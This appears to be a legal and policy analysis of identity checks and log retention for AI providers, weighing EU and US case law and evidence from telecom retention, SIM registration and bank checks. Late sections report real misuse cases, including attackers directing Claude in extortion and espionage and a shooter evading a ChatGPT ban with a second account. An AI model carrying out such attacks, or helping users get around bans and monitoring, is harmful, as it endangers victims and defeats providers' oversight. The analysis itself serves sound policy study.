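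Police and prosecutors want common rules for practical reasons. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, say that operators routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. A German investigator following a suspect into Austria and then Spain may find no retention duty in Austria and a year of records in Spain. Since August 2026 she can send an order directly to a provider in another member state, but the provider can hand over only the data it still has.

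Most governments also think targeting is unworkable. The Council paper, which summarises national officials' views, gives their reasons. The police can't know in advance who will commit a crime or where. Retention based on criminal records misses first-time offenders and foreigners, and criminals can move to an area that the law doesn't cover. If retention covered only high-crime districts, a murder in a quiet village would be less likely to be solved than one in those districts. The officials also say that the setup of operators' networks makes it difficult or even impossible to store data for one area and not the next. Governments also point out that phone records can be used to clear innocent suspects as well as to convict guilty ones.

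They would mostly prefer to retain data on everyone for about a year, and no less than six months, with different rules for different kinds of data and strict controls on access. The Commission's 2011 evaluation of the old directive gives some support to the lower figure. About 70 per cent of the data police requested was at most three months old, and about 90 per cent at most six. But what police request depends on what data exists. In a 2020 study for the Commission, police most often requested data up to a year old in countries with mandatory retention, and three to six months old in countries without it.

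The Meijers Committee, a Dutch group of legal experts, objects that strict access rules can't make up for excessive storage, as the Court also said in 2016. EDRi argues that companies already keep plenty of data for their own purposes, that less intrusive methods exist, and that nobody has shown that mass retention significantly improves results. Every new archive is also a target for hackers. EDRi wants the Commission to take countries to court over mass retention instead of legalising what many of them do anyway.

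The Court ruled against general data retention for fighting crime after about 20 governments had explained their practical needs to it in the main cases. For that reason, the French Senate's law committee doubted the complaint that the judges don't understand police work.

Telecom companies want one set of rules in place of 27 national ones, and compensation for their costs. Microsoft accepts common rules if they cover only subscriber information and traffic data that providers already hold, and suggests exempting small firms and companies that serve other businesses. Some services would have to change how they work. Signal, for example, hides the sender of a message even from itself, so it has no record of the sender to retain.

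Most governments want the new law to cover much more than telephone companies. Only about 3 per cent of mobile messages are still sent as SMS or MMS, and the rest go through apps such as WhatsApp. In the Council paper, governments also propose including cloud storage, virtual private networks, gaming platforms, food delivery services and car manufacturers. The paper doesn't mention chatbots, but most governments want a law they could extend to new kinds of service later.

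## Applying the proportionality test to AI providers

No European court appears to have ruled on a law that makes AI providers check identities or keep logs, so applying the telecom rulings to them means reasoning by analogy. American courts have ruled on who may read AI chats, but hardly at all on whether a government may order companies to keep them. Three designs show where the difficulties lie:

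- (a) A compute check. Compute providers verify the identity and ownership of any customer who rents enough computing power for $10^{26}$ operations, much as Egan and Heim proposed.
- (b) A metadata mandate. Model providers verify every user's identity and keep six months of metadata, such as the time, network address and token count of each request.
- (c) A prompt archive. Model providers keep everyone's prompts and outputs for six months, even if the user deletes them.

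Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law requiring AI providers to identify their customers or retain logs needs a clear legal basis and must pass the proportionality test. The test's steps are legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. A measure is suitable if it contributes to its aim, and necessary if nothing less intrusive would work as well. The Charter also forbids any measure that destroys the "essence" of a right, however useful the measure is.

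### Telecom rules, the GDPR or both?

Most of the retention rulings rest on the ePrivacy Directive, which covers electronic communications services, including, since 2020, apps that people use to message each other. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside the directive because a chatbot is not a person. The directive still covers messages between the human users of a messaging app that has a built-in chatbot. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, applies in both cases because account records and most prompts are personal data.

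A government would gain little by arguing that only the GDPR applies. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), the Court of Justice also considered a French law that required hosting companies, which store material for their users, to keep data about those users. It held that the GDPR, read with the Charter, rules out general and indiscriminate retention by hosting companies too. A model provider that stores conversations looks much like a hosting company. The best counterargument is that a court could find the intrusion smaller, because people use hosting companies to publish things to others, while a chatbot's records don't show whom anyone talks to.

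The European Data Protection Board has also warned against retention duties for all current and future data handlers. It thinks such duties could amount to mass surveillance, González Vidal and Mildebrath report.

### (a) Checking who rents the chips

The compute check needs a statute that states the threshold and lists what providers must collect. The 2024 US proposal left its training threshold to later rules, which might be a weakness in Europe, where people must be able to tell from the law whether it applies to them. Preventing cyberattacks and weapons development is a legitimate aim.

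Suitability is the hardest step. The check does not catch a dangerous developer who owns chips, needs less computing than the threshold or splits the work among several providers. The Court requires little at this step, though. In 2014 it accepted phone and internet records as a suitable tool even though criminals could communicate in ways the directive didn't cover. Suitability therefore depends on how many dangerous projects need to rent more computing than the threshold, because collecting customers' passports serves no purpose if almost none do.

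Necessity and balance are easier to show, because the check covers a few dozen customers, nearly all of them companies. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. The companies' directors and owners still have privacy rights. In 2022 the Court struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public, but it did not stop banks and authorities from using them. A provider could therefore probably keep a file on a customer's directors and owners and show it to a regulator, as long as nobody published it.

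The compute check would probably survive the proportionality test. The strongest objection would be to the warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest, such as internet traffic from a "country of concern". The Court wants objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and the traffic criterion could put a company under suspicion because of where its engineers' families live.

### (b) A name and six months of metadata

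Some parts of the metadata mandate would probably be lawful on their own, since the Court allows general retention of identity data and, under conditions, of IP addresses. In 2020 the Strasbourg court also upheld a German law requiring buyers of prepaid SIM cards to register. But the mandate would attach a verified name to the time and IP address of every request, and the 2024 copyright ruling depended on keeping such records apart. The CCBE (2025), which represents Europe's bar associations, calls this "non-linkability" a key principle of the case law.

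The statute would have to specify which crimes justify access. According to CCBE, EU law has no common definition of serious crime. In 2024 the Court accepted an Italian rule that allows access for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, provided that a court reviews each request and can refuse it when the offence is clearly not serious. In 2023 it held that authorities may not reuse data kept for fighting serious crime in investigations of corruption-related misconduct in office. A government that collects records to stop bioweapons therefore could not use them in a disciplinary case against a civil servant.

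Fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim, and metadata are suitable for some of that work, such as connecting the accounts in a distillation campaign. Necessity is the hardest step. The Court rejected general retention of traffic and location data because they permit "very precise conclusions" about people's private lives, and it isn't obvious that AI metadata permit such conclusions. If a man asks for a recipe every evening, the log shows a short request at about six o'clock, but not what he asked for. However, his network addresses may also show when he is at home, at work or in a hotel, and if he uses a mental-health app that runs its own model, the provider's name reveals the subject of his requests.

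Whether a log-retention mandate is proportionate would depend on how much a stranger can learn from the records, which researchers could test. They could give analysts six months of volunteers' metadata and compare the analysts' guesses about health, religion and relationships with the truth. If the guesses were mostly wrong, a court might treat the records like IP addresses. If the analysts succeeded, the mandate would be lawful only during a serious threat to national security.

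CCBE gives an example of how metadata can mislead. A man who fears he has broken the law phones a lawyer several times in one day, and the lawyer tells him he has done nothing wrong. Investigators later find records of the calls and suggest he must have known he was guilty. A burst of late-night requests to a legal-advice app could lead investigators to the same mistake.

The mandate as described would probably fail the proportionality test in the EU, because six months of network addresses under a verified name come close to a location record. A version that stored names and network addresses separately and kept nothing else would be much more likely to pass. The strongest argument for keeping more is Advocate General Szpunar's proposal, which the judges have not adopted.

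### (c) Everyone's prompts and outputs

A clear statute could authorise the prompt archive, and its aim would be legitimate. It is also the most suitable of the three designs for catching someone who asks for help with a pathogen, since the evidence is in the prompts. The hardest question is whether the archive destroys the essence of the right to privacy, because if it does, the Court would not weigh its benefits.

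The EU Court of Justice found in 2014 and 2016 that telecom data retention did not compromise the essence of the right to privacy, because operators kept no content. In its 2015 *Schrems* judgment on data transfers to the United States, it held that giving authorities generalised access to content does compromise that essence. The European Court of Human Rights used similar language about the Russian law in *Podchasov*. Neither court has decided whether a law compromises the essence of the right if it requires companies to store all content but lets the police read it only with a judge's order about a particular person.

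The best defence of archiving AI conversations is that the Schrems ruling concerned access, and the retention order would keep access narrow. Providers also already store many of these conversations. The case against the archive is that the 2016 judgment linked the essence of the right to privacy directly to whether companies retain content, and that prompts can be more intimate than letters. The case against looks stronger, though it is inferred from cases about other services.

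The outcome would depend on whether anyone can open or search the archive without suspecting a particular person. A law that made providers scan everyone's chats and report suspicious ones would come close to generalised access. Sending the archive to an intelligence service would be worse. In its 2020 *Privacy International* judgment, a case about national security, the Court barred the general transmission even of traffic and location data to such agencies.

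Even a locked archive would probably fail the necessity test, because the Court is unlikely to allow broader retention of the text itself than of traffic data. The archive would also raise problems at the balancing stage, because it would hold a lot of innocent and very private material. Lawyers' work is especially hard to protect. CCBE argues that the right to a fair trial is absolute and that authorities should never have access to communications it protects. To exempt those communications, a provider would have to know which users were lawyers and which were clients drafting letters to their lawyers.

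### What American police may read

US law has no general proportionality test. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and the police normally need a warrant to obtain a record if doing so counts as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, obtaining information that people voluntarily gave to a company does not count as a search. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

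In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception to the third-party doctrine, under which the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect information people share with companies. The exception covered seven days of phone location data, because such data reveal a great deal and nobody with a phone can avoid producing them. *Chatrie v. United States* widened the exception in June 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police had obtained a warrant for Google's records of the phones nearby. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining two hours of one man's location history was a search, even though he had switched the feature on himself and the period was short, since the police could choose those hours from a record of nearly everything he did. The majority left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

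The case was about location, so applying it to chatbots is again an analogy, but a good one. Justice Kagan compared location history to emails, documents and calendars that "a user reasonably views as his own" even though they are on Google's servers. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue that this ruling and *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals-court ruling that required a warrant for the content of stored emails, together protect prompts. EFF, a digital-rights group, thinks a warrant was already necessary.

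The opposite argument also has support. Justice Alito wrote in his *Chatrie* dissent that Google searches and Amazon purchases still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine. According to Fallon, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a panel that warned that a chatbot's design could weaken the user's claim, for example if plug-ins pass the conversation to several other companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the Congressional Research Service found in May that no federal court seemed to have settled the question, and Suarez and Mieczkowski still called it open in July.

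Metadata have less protection than the content of requests. *Chatrie* did not overrule *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 case on dialled telephone numbers, and the time and length of a request are more like a dialled number than a diary. Six months of network addresses might get more protection if they showed where someone had been.

The federal Stored Communications Act partly fills the gap. It requires the government to obtain anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of record. According to Stanford CIS (2026), surveillance-law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell argue that a prompt counts as the "contents" of a communication under the Act even if no second person is involved.

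Investigators already use warrants to obtain chatbot records. In September 2025, federal agents knew a suspect in a child-exploitation case only by his online username. He had told an undercover officer that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents got a warrant that identified him by that prompt and ordered OpenAI to disclose his name and account records. The prompt was unusual enough to point to one person. A warrant for everyone who asked about arsenic would be much harder to defend, because in 2024 a federal appeals court struck down a location warrant as a "general warrant", the kind of open-ended search the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent.

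### What American law could make providers record

The Fourth Amendment limits requirements to keep records less than it limits government access to them. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring banks to keep customer records, reasoning that keeping them did not violate depositors' rights when the government had not yet obtained them. By analogy, the compute check and the metadata mandate could require providers to keep similar records.

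*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a duty much like KYC. Los Angeles made hotels record their guests' names, addresses, cars and payment methods, keep the records for 90 days and show them to police on demand. Some guests, such as those who paid in cash, had to present photo identification. A hotelier who refused an inspection could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records, so it remained in place.

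A law that let officials open a compute provider's customer files at will would have the same defect. Congress could fix it by letting providers contest a demand before complying. The government might argue that renting out powerful chips is a "closely regulated" business, like selling firearms, where inspectors need less permission. But the Court refused to put hotels in that category, and cloud computing has far less history of close regulation than firearms do. *Patel* also protects only the provider, not its customers.

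The bank case may not answer one objection to the prompt archive. Discussing the New York Times order, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *The Surveillance State* argues that forcing a company to keep chats it would otherwise delete is itself a seizure. Justice Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* gives this some support. He would treat a user's data as the user's property, partly because the user can delete it, and a retention law takes that power away. But no other justice joined him, and no ruling described here applies the theory to a retention law. The opposing argument, probably stronger for now, is that OpenAI owns its logs just as a bank owns its copy of a cheque.

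### Anonymous speech and age checks

In the US, the First Amendment is the greater obstacle to the metadata mandate. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995. A 1965 case is closer to chatbots because it concerned readers. Federal law required people to request communist mail from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it, and the Court thought this would deter them from receiving it. A user who must show a passport before asking an AI about communism is in a similar position. These cases have not settled whether the protection extends to a conversation with a machine. A government would reply that an identity rule for opening an account regulates a business, not speech, because it applies whatever the user writes.

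*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gives the government limited support. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the Texas age check for pornography websites. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that states may keep sexual material from children, and that adults have no right to see it without proving their age.

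The reasoning in *Paxton* would cover an erotic chatbot service, but it doesn't justify checking everyone who uses a general assistant, which mostly writes things that children may lawfully read. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny to the metadata mandate, it would have to ask whether identifying fewer people or keeping less data would work as well. That question is close to the necessity step in the EU's test.

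### Whether AI chats are confidential or privileged

A conversation can be private without being privileged. The police may need a warrant to read someone's letters to a friend, but a court can still use the letters as evidence. Attorney-client privilege is much narrower than privacy and covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice.

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, asked Claude about his defence after learning that he was under investigation. The FBI found about 31 records of these chats when it searched his home, so it did not need Anthropic's logs. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that the chats were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on the chats and disclose them to third parties, including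 regulators. Heppner also lost under the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, because his lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that the result might be different if they had. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) adds that Rakoff did not decide how a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would affect the ruling.

Other courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan applied work-product protection to a woman who represented herself and used ChatGPT to draft her filings. He treated the AI as a tool rather than a third person, according to Robo Rhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence*. Gil (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, that a Texas court held that privilege covered a ChatGPT consultation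 in a commercial dispute. In June, a federal judge in Manhattan let stand a warrant to OpenAI for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT records but left the defendant free to claim privilege over particular items later.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* distinguishes the provider's records, which no privilege protects as such, from a person's work product. The courts have not settled whether people lose work-product protection by preparing their case with an AI. The strongest argument for protecting them is that a person without a lawyer who types notes into ChatGPT is doing what another person does in a word processor. *Chatrie*, decided after *Heppner*, also weakens the idea that using a company's service means giving up privacy, though it did not concern privilege.

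A prompt archive could conflict with confidentiality orders in lawsuits. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court allowed parties to put confidential material into an AI tool only if the provider's contract bars it from training on the material and gives a right to have the material deleted (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery*). A provider required to keep every prompt for six months could not promise to delete that material any sooner.

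Courts do sometimes want a log of AI use, however. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling about an expert witness whose team used AI prompts to choose which documents she reviewed. The rules required her side to disclose the basis for her opinions. The judge held that this included the prompts, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

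## Whether identity checks and stored records help to prevent or solve crime

The European courts accepted that stored phone records help the police without asking for figures, and for years few figures existed. A study of 12 countries now suggests that retention laws reduced theft, but its results are less reliable than they appear. The evidence on SIM card registration and identity checks by banks is weaker, and for AI there are only individual cases.

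### Crime before and after retention laws

*Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023) compares recorded crime in 147 regions of 12 EU countries from 2000 to 2019. The comparison was possible because governments implemented the 2006 directive at different times. Denmark and Spain, for example, had retention laws from 2007, while Belgium had none until 2013. If crime fell in Denmark after 2007 but stayed the same in Belgium, the law might be the reason. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in crime rather than levels, so it doesn't matter if Denmark always had more crime than Belgium.

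Maennig and Wilhelm controlled for income, unemployment, education, age, population density and each region's existing trend. They assumed that the timing of the laws depended on attitudes to privacy, not on crime. That assumption seems fairly safe, since the directive required governments to act and courts later struck down several of the laws.

The table gives their main estimates, in per cent. These compare regions that adopted a law with regions that did not have one yet, and regions that repealed a law with regions that kept theirs. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

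| Years since the change | All crime, new law | Property crime, new law | All crime, repeal | Property crime, repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1† | −0.9† | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| 1 | −4.9 | −3.6† | +4.1 | +8.3 |
| 2 | −8.3 | −8.2 | +4.3 | +8.9 |
| 3 | −9.7 | −7.3† | +3.8† | +9.6 |

Crime hardly changed in the year a law took effect, but was 8.0 per cent lower after two years and 9.3 per cent lower after three (log differences of 0.083 and 0.097). After a repeal, crime rose again. Maennig and Wilhelm found no effect on violent crime, and suggest that people who commit it often act on emotion without weighing the risk of arrest.

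The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026) summarises the later version of the study, which covers 11 countries and reaches much the same result. Property crime fell by 7 to 8 per cent after two years, and violent crime did not change significantly. The police solved only slightly more crimes than before, so Maennig attributes most of the fall to offenders' fear of being caught. He says the effect may fade as offenders find new methods.

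### How reliable is the result?

Retention laws appear to increase crime when analysed with the standard statistical method. Maennig and Wilhelm tried that method too, and it showed total crime 1.7 per cent higher and property crime 4.6 per cent higher one year after a law began. They have a good explanation for this result.

Suppose retention cuts crime by 2 per cent in its first year, 5 per cent by the second and 9 per cent by the third. The standard method compares a country that has just started retention with countries that started earlier, as well as with those that haven't started. If it compares a country in its first year with one moving from its second year to its third, crime falls by 2 points in the country that has just started and by 4 in the other. The law then appears to have raised crime by 2 points, although it reduced crime in both countries.

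Their preferred method avoids this by using only countries that don't have the law yet as the comparison group. This is the better comparison, but the group shrinks as more countries adopt the law. According to their list of dates, Belgium was the only one of the 12 still without a law in 2012. The Netherlands, Poland and Portugal started in 2009, so the three-year results for those countries depend on a comparison with Belgium alone.

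The 147 regions also make the sample look larger than it is. Retention laws are national, so every German region got the same law on the same day, along with any change in how German police count crimes. Maennig and Wilhelm calculated their margins of error as if regions in the same country were independent. If a country has $m$ regions and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the true standard error is larger by a factor of roughly

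$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 12 regions per country and a correlation of 0.2, the corrected standard errors would be about 1.8 times the published ones. The three-year estimate for all crime is 2.7 times its published standard error, but would be only 1.5 times the corrected one. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so neither the three-year nor the two-year estimate would still qualify. The actual correlation is unknown, but 0.2 would not be surprising for regions that share a government, a police system and an economy.

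The size of the effect also depends on the adjustment for trends. Without it, the estimated fall in total crime is 4.1 per cent after two years and 5.9 per cent after three. The working paper also contains what look like copying errors. Its property-crime results are identical to four decimal places with and without the trend adjustment. The results meant to account for the share of crimes solved are identical to those in an earlier table, despite using about 40 per cent fewer observations. Readers therefore can't use these two checks to judge whether the findings are reliable.

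The working paper can't show much about whether the laws affected violent crime, because violent crime was already following different trends across the regions before the laws began. Fraud appears to jump by more than 30 per cent after a repeal, but this estimate has the same problem, since fraud was already developing differently in the countries that later repealed their laws. Maennig and Wilhelm could not study cybercrime, the category closest to the misuse of AI, because too few countries counted it.

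The repeals are the best evidence that the effect is real, since a coincidence would have to explain both the fall in crime when the laws came in and the rise when they were repealed. But four of the five repeals in the sample happened in 2014 and 2015, so something else that changed in those countries around then could explain much of the increase. The timing is also a little odd, because property crime rose by 4.1 per cent in the year of a repeal, while Maennig and Wilhelm think offenders took at least a year to learn about the new laws. Perhaps offenders heard about repeals sooner because a court striking down a surveillance law gets more attention than a parliament passing one.

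Retaining phone records may well have deterred some theft, though nobody knows very precisely how much. We shouldn't expect the same from AI logs. A burglar's phone connects to nearby masts even if he never uses it to plan the burglary, so phone records can help with almost any crime committed by someone carrying a phone. AI logs contain only what people choose to ask a model, and few burglars need a model's help to commit a burglary.

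### What the police can show

Police forces mostly don't record how often stored data helps solve a case, though such records could settle part of the argument. The European Commission's 2011 figures show how old the data police requested was, but not whether it was useful. For a 2020 Commission study, researchers asked police in how many cases metadata had been decisive. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that the police could not give precise and reliable statistics, though interviews suggested that retention had helped indirectly in some cases.

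Germany's Constitutional Court ended data retention overnight in March 2010, which let researchers test whether it had affected how many crimes were solved. Albrecht's *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* summarises the study, by the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg. The researchers examined the share of crimes that police solved from 1987 to 2010. They found no sign that the end of retention had changed it, even for computer crime, and no improvement in 2008, when operators were storing the data. Most of the murders that police had cited as difficult or impossible to solve without the data had been solved.

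In 2009, Switzerland had required data retention for about ten years but did not solve a systematically larger share of crimes than Germany. This comparison is limited evidence about the effect of retention, because Germany also had a retention law that year, although an interim court order restricted how police could use the data.

National totals would also miss a modest benefit. German police recorded about 5.9 million crimes in 2010. If stored data had solved an extra 10,000 of them, the share of solved crimes would have risen by

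$$\frac{10{,}000}{5{,}900{,}000} \approx 0.17\ \text{percentage points},$$

which would disappear among the ordinary ups and downs. Still, 10,000 solved cases would matter a great deal to the victims. The Max Planck researchers said themselves that their study was a snapshot based on very uncertain data.

The investigators interviewed were much more worried than one would expect from the statistics, especially about internet crime. Without IP records they were often stuck, and one officer compared the internet to roads without number plates. Officers also said that because the data could vanish at any time, some police forces requested it before they had narrowed down their suspects. Others tapped phones instead, which is a greater intrusion on privacy.

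The investigators were probably right about IP addresses, since the later German figures show how quickly abuse-image cases become untraceable. The benefit is harder to find for murders and burglaries, where police have other evidence.

Even when records exist, searching them can also produce few leads. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who campaigns against retention, cites the US National Security Agency's programme to find terrorists by searching phone companies' records for their contacts. It produced new leads in only two cases, and the agency abandoned it in 2019. This is weak evidence of how useful records are in ordinary police work, where officers usually start with a crime and a suspect's number.

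### Registered SIM cards

Mandatory SIM card registration is the closest precedent for making every AI user prove their identity, because it covers a cheap service that nearly everyone uses. More than 150 countries require it. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, reviewed these laws in 2013 and 2016, and both times reported finding no empirical evidence that registration directly reduced crime. Operators pay for the checks, so the GSMA isn't neutral, but governments have produced little evidence to contradict it.

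Critics most often cite Mexico, where the government began requiring people to register their phones in 2009, mainly to stop kidnappers and extortionists from using anonymous numbers. According to the GSMA, extortion calls rose by 40 per cent and kidnappings by 8 per cent between 2009 and 2010. Mexico repealed the law after about three years. A legislative review concluded that the law had wrongly assumed criminals would use phones registered in their own names.

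The Mexican figures show that any benefit from registration was too small to notice in a country with a severe crime problem, but they don't prove that registration was useless. Violence between drug gangs was growing rapidly at the time, and without a comparable country that had no registry, nobody can say how many kidnappings there would have been otherwise. Mexico began registering phone users again in January 2026, so its government evidently still expects some benefit.

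Britain decided against requiring SIM card registration. After the London bombings of July 2005, a group of officials and experts considered it and concluded that it would bring no significant new benefit to investigators. Britain already retained call records, and police can often use such records to identify an unregistered phone's user from where the phone is at night and which numbers it calls. An anonymous AI account gives police less to work with, so a correct name might help them more there than it does on a SIM card.

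### What bank checks recover

Banks have checked their customers for much longer than phone companies have, and have spent far more doing it, yet criminals keep nearly all of their money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent, and probably about 0.2 per cent, of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Europol estimated that EU countries finally confiscated 1.1 per cent of criminal profits from 2010 to 2014.

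In a 2020 article, the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering rules help authorities recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that crime generates each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on complying. By these estimates, businesses spend more than $100 for each dollar recovered. All three figures are rough, since criminals hide their income.

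Money recovered is also a poor measure of prevention. A lock on a shop door can prevent theft without recovering anything. Banks' checks on customers may likewise stop some people from laundering money and make it slower and more expensive for the rest. Nobody has measured this effect well, and it could be worth more than the money seized.

Investigators use banks' reports. The US tax agency's criminal investigation branch says that more than 80 per cent of the cases it recommends for prosecution involve someone whom a bank or other business had reported. But American banks file more than 20 million reports a year, most of them routine notices of large cash payments, so many suspects would appear in the files by chance. Europol found in 2017 that EU authorities further investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports.

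In an experiment published in 2012, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested more directly whether firms carry out the checks at all. They posed as consultants who wanted untraceable companies and wrote to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. Almost all these countries had agreed to the international rules. An AI mandate that applied only to the largest providers would cover far fewer firms, so a regulator could test them in the same way fairly cheaply.

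After a crime, identity checks by AI providers would also be less useful than those by banks. A bank can freeze an account and return the money to the victim, but an AI provider can't take back an exploit its model has already written.

### Attacks that AI companies caught

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported shutting down more than 40 networks since February 2024, including propaganda campaigns, scams and hacking groups. These reports are the best public record of how criminals use AI, and they can help show whether the companies would have done any better if the law had required them to keep logs or check identities.

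In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. He stole their data and threatened to publish it unless they paid, in some cases more than $500,000. Anthropic found the activity, banned the accounts and passed technical details to other companies. It already had the logs it needed, so a retention mandate would not have helped. An identity check might have helped a lot, because the police would have had his name if he had used his own passport, and he might have gone elsewhere if he had been unwilling to.

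The same report described North Koreans who used Claude to get remote jobs at American technology companies and then to do the work. An identity check on Claude's users would probably have done little to stop them, because they had already passed employers' checks with false or borrowed identities, and employers normally examine a new programmer more closely than a software company examines a subscriber.

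In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic mapped the operation in about ten days, well within the 30 days it ordinarily kept API records. A state can also issue its spies genuine passports in any name, which could get them through identity checks. The checks would still add some effort for each account, so they are more promising against distillation, which needs many accounts.

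These examples may make voluntary logs look better than they are. A company can report only the misuse it noticed using the logs it had. If an attacker used a service that stored nothing, or the company deleted the evidence before anyone complained, there is no report. The published cases therefore show that the two companies' own logs are often sufficient, but not how often logs were missing.

Such gaps are most likely at smaller providers. OpenAI and Anthropic have teams that look for misuse and a commercial reason to keep 30 days of records. A start-up that runs an open-weight model on rented chips may have neither. If a retention mandate would help, it would probably be at these smaller providers, but the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic contain almost no evidence about them.

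### Chat logs as evidence

Police usually have to know whose chats they want before they can request them. In its law enforcement policy, OpenAI (2025) asks for a valid subpoena, court order or search warrant that unambiguously identifies the account and specifies the period. The company reports receiving 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosing information from 132 accounts. These numbers have surely grown since, but they were tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

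In one early case that got a lot of attention, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025 and died in it. Police announced within a week that he had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives. They knew who he was and had his devices, and the conversations were only days old, so an identity-check or log-retention mandate would not have helped them.

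In October 2025, US prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They cited a picture of a burning city that he had asked ChatGPT to create in July 2024, about 15 months before his arrest. By then, a six-month retention mandate would no longer have covered the picture. It probably survived because ChatGPT keeps a conversation until its user deletes it. The picture is weak evidence by itself, since many innocent people ask for pictures of disasters.

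An identity check ought to be most useful when investigators have a prompt and want a name, as the federal agents did with the Sherlock Holmes prompt. Forbes, which revealed the warrant, reported that they seem to have identified the man without OpenAI's data, from details of his life that he had told the undercover officer. Even without a formal check, a paid account normally comes with a name and a card number.

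Investigators also do not always need the AI company's help, as Heppner's case showed. In another case, police in Missouri found a student's confession to vandalising cars in the ChatGPT app on his phone.

None of these cases depended on a chat that the company had deleted, but one could. For example, a man might ask ChatGPT how to poison his wife, delete the conversation that evening and become a suspect three months later. OpenAI would by then have erased its copy. This is the strongest case for a retention mandate, because a careful criminal is the kind of user who deletes chats. The police might still recover the chat from his phone, or he might be convicted on other evidence, such as a receipt for the poison.

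AI companies could publish how many valid requests for records failed because the records no longer existed, and how old those records would have been. The German debate about IP addresses became much clearer once the police had counted the cases they could trace after 14 and 26 days. Without a similar count for AI, legislators can only guess whether six months is the right retention period.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

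On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI's software for detecting misuse had flagged her ChatGPT account, and the company banned it in June 2025 without telling the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, writes that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

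1News (2026) reported that OpenAI's rule was to contact the police if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company had seen no credible or imminent planning. After the shooting, OpenAI employees gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) information about her and her use of ChatGPT.

The log was therefore available when it mattered, and OpenAI's staff still had it eight months later. If a mandate had required OpenAI to keep prompts for six months, that period would have ended in December. If anything went wrong, it was the decision not to report her. The provincial government thinks that decision was decisive. It sued OpenAI in California in September, arguing that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That depends on what the police would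 have done with a report of violent fantasies and no stated plan, which is hard to know.

An identity check is arguably more relevant, because the ban did not work. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes how the shooter got around OpenAI's system for keeping banned users out. OpenAI found the second account only after the RCMP announced her name. If it had required a passport or driving licence and allowed one account per person, it would probably have recognised her when she tried to return.

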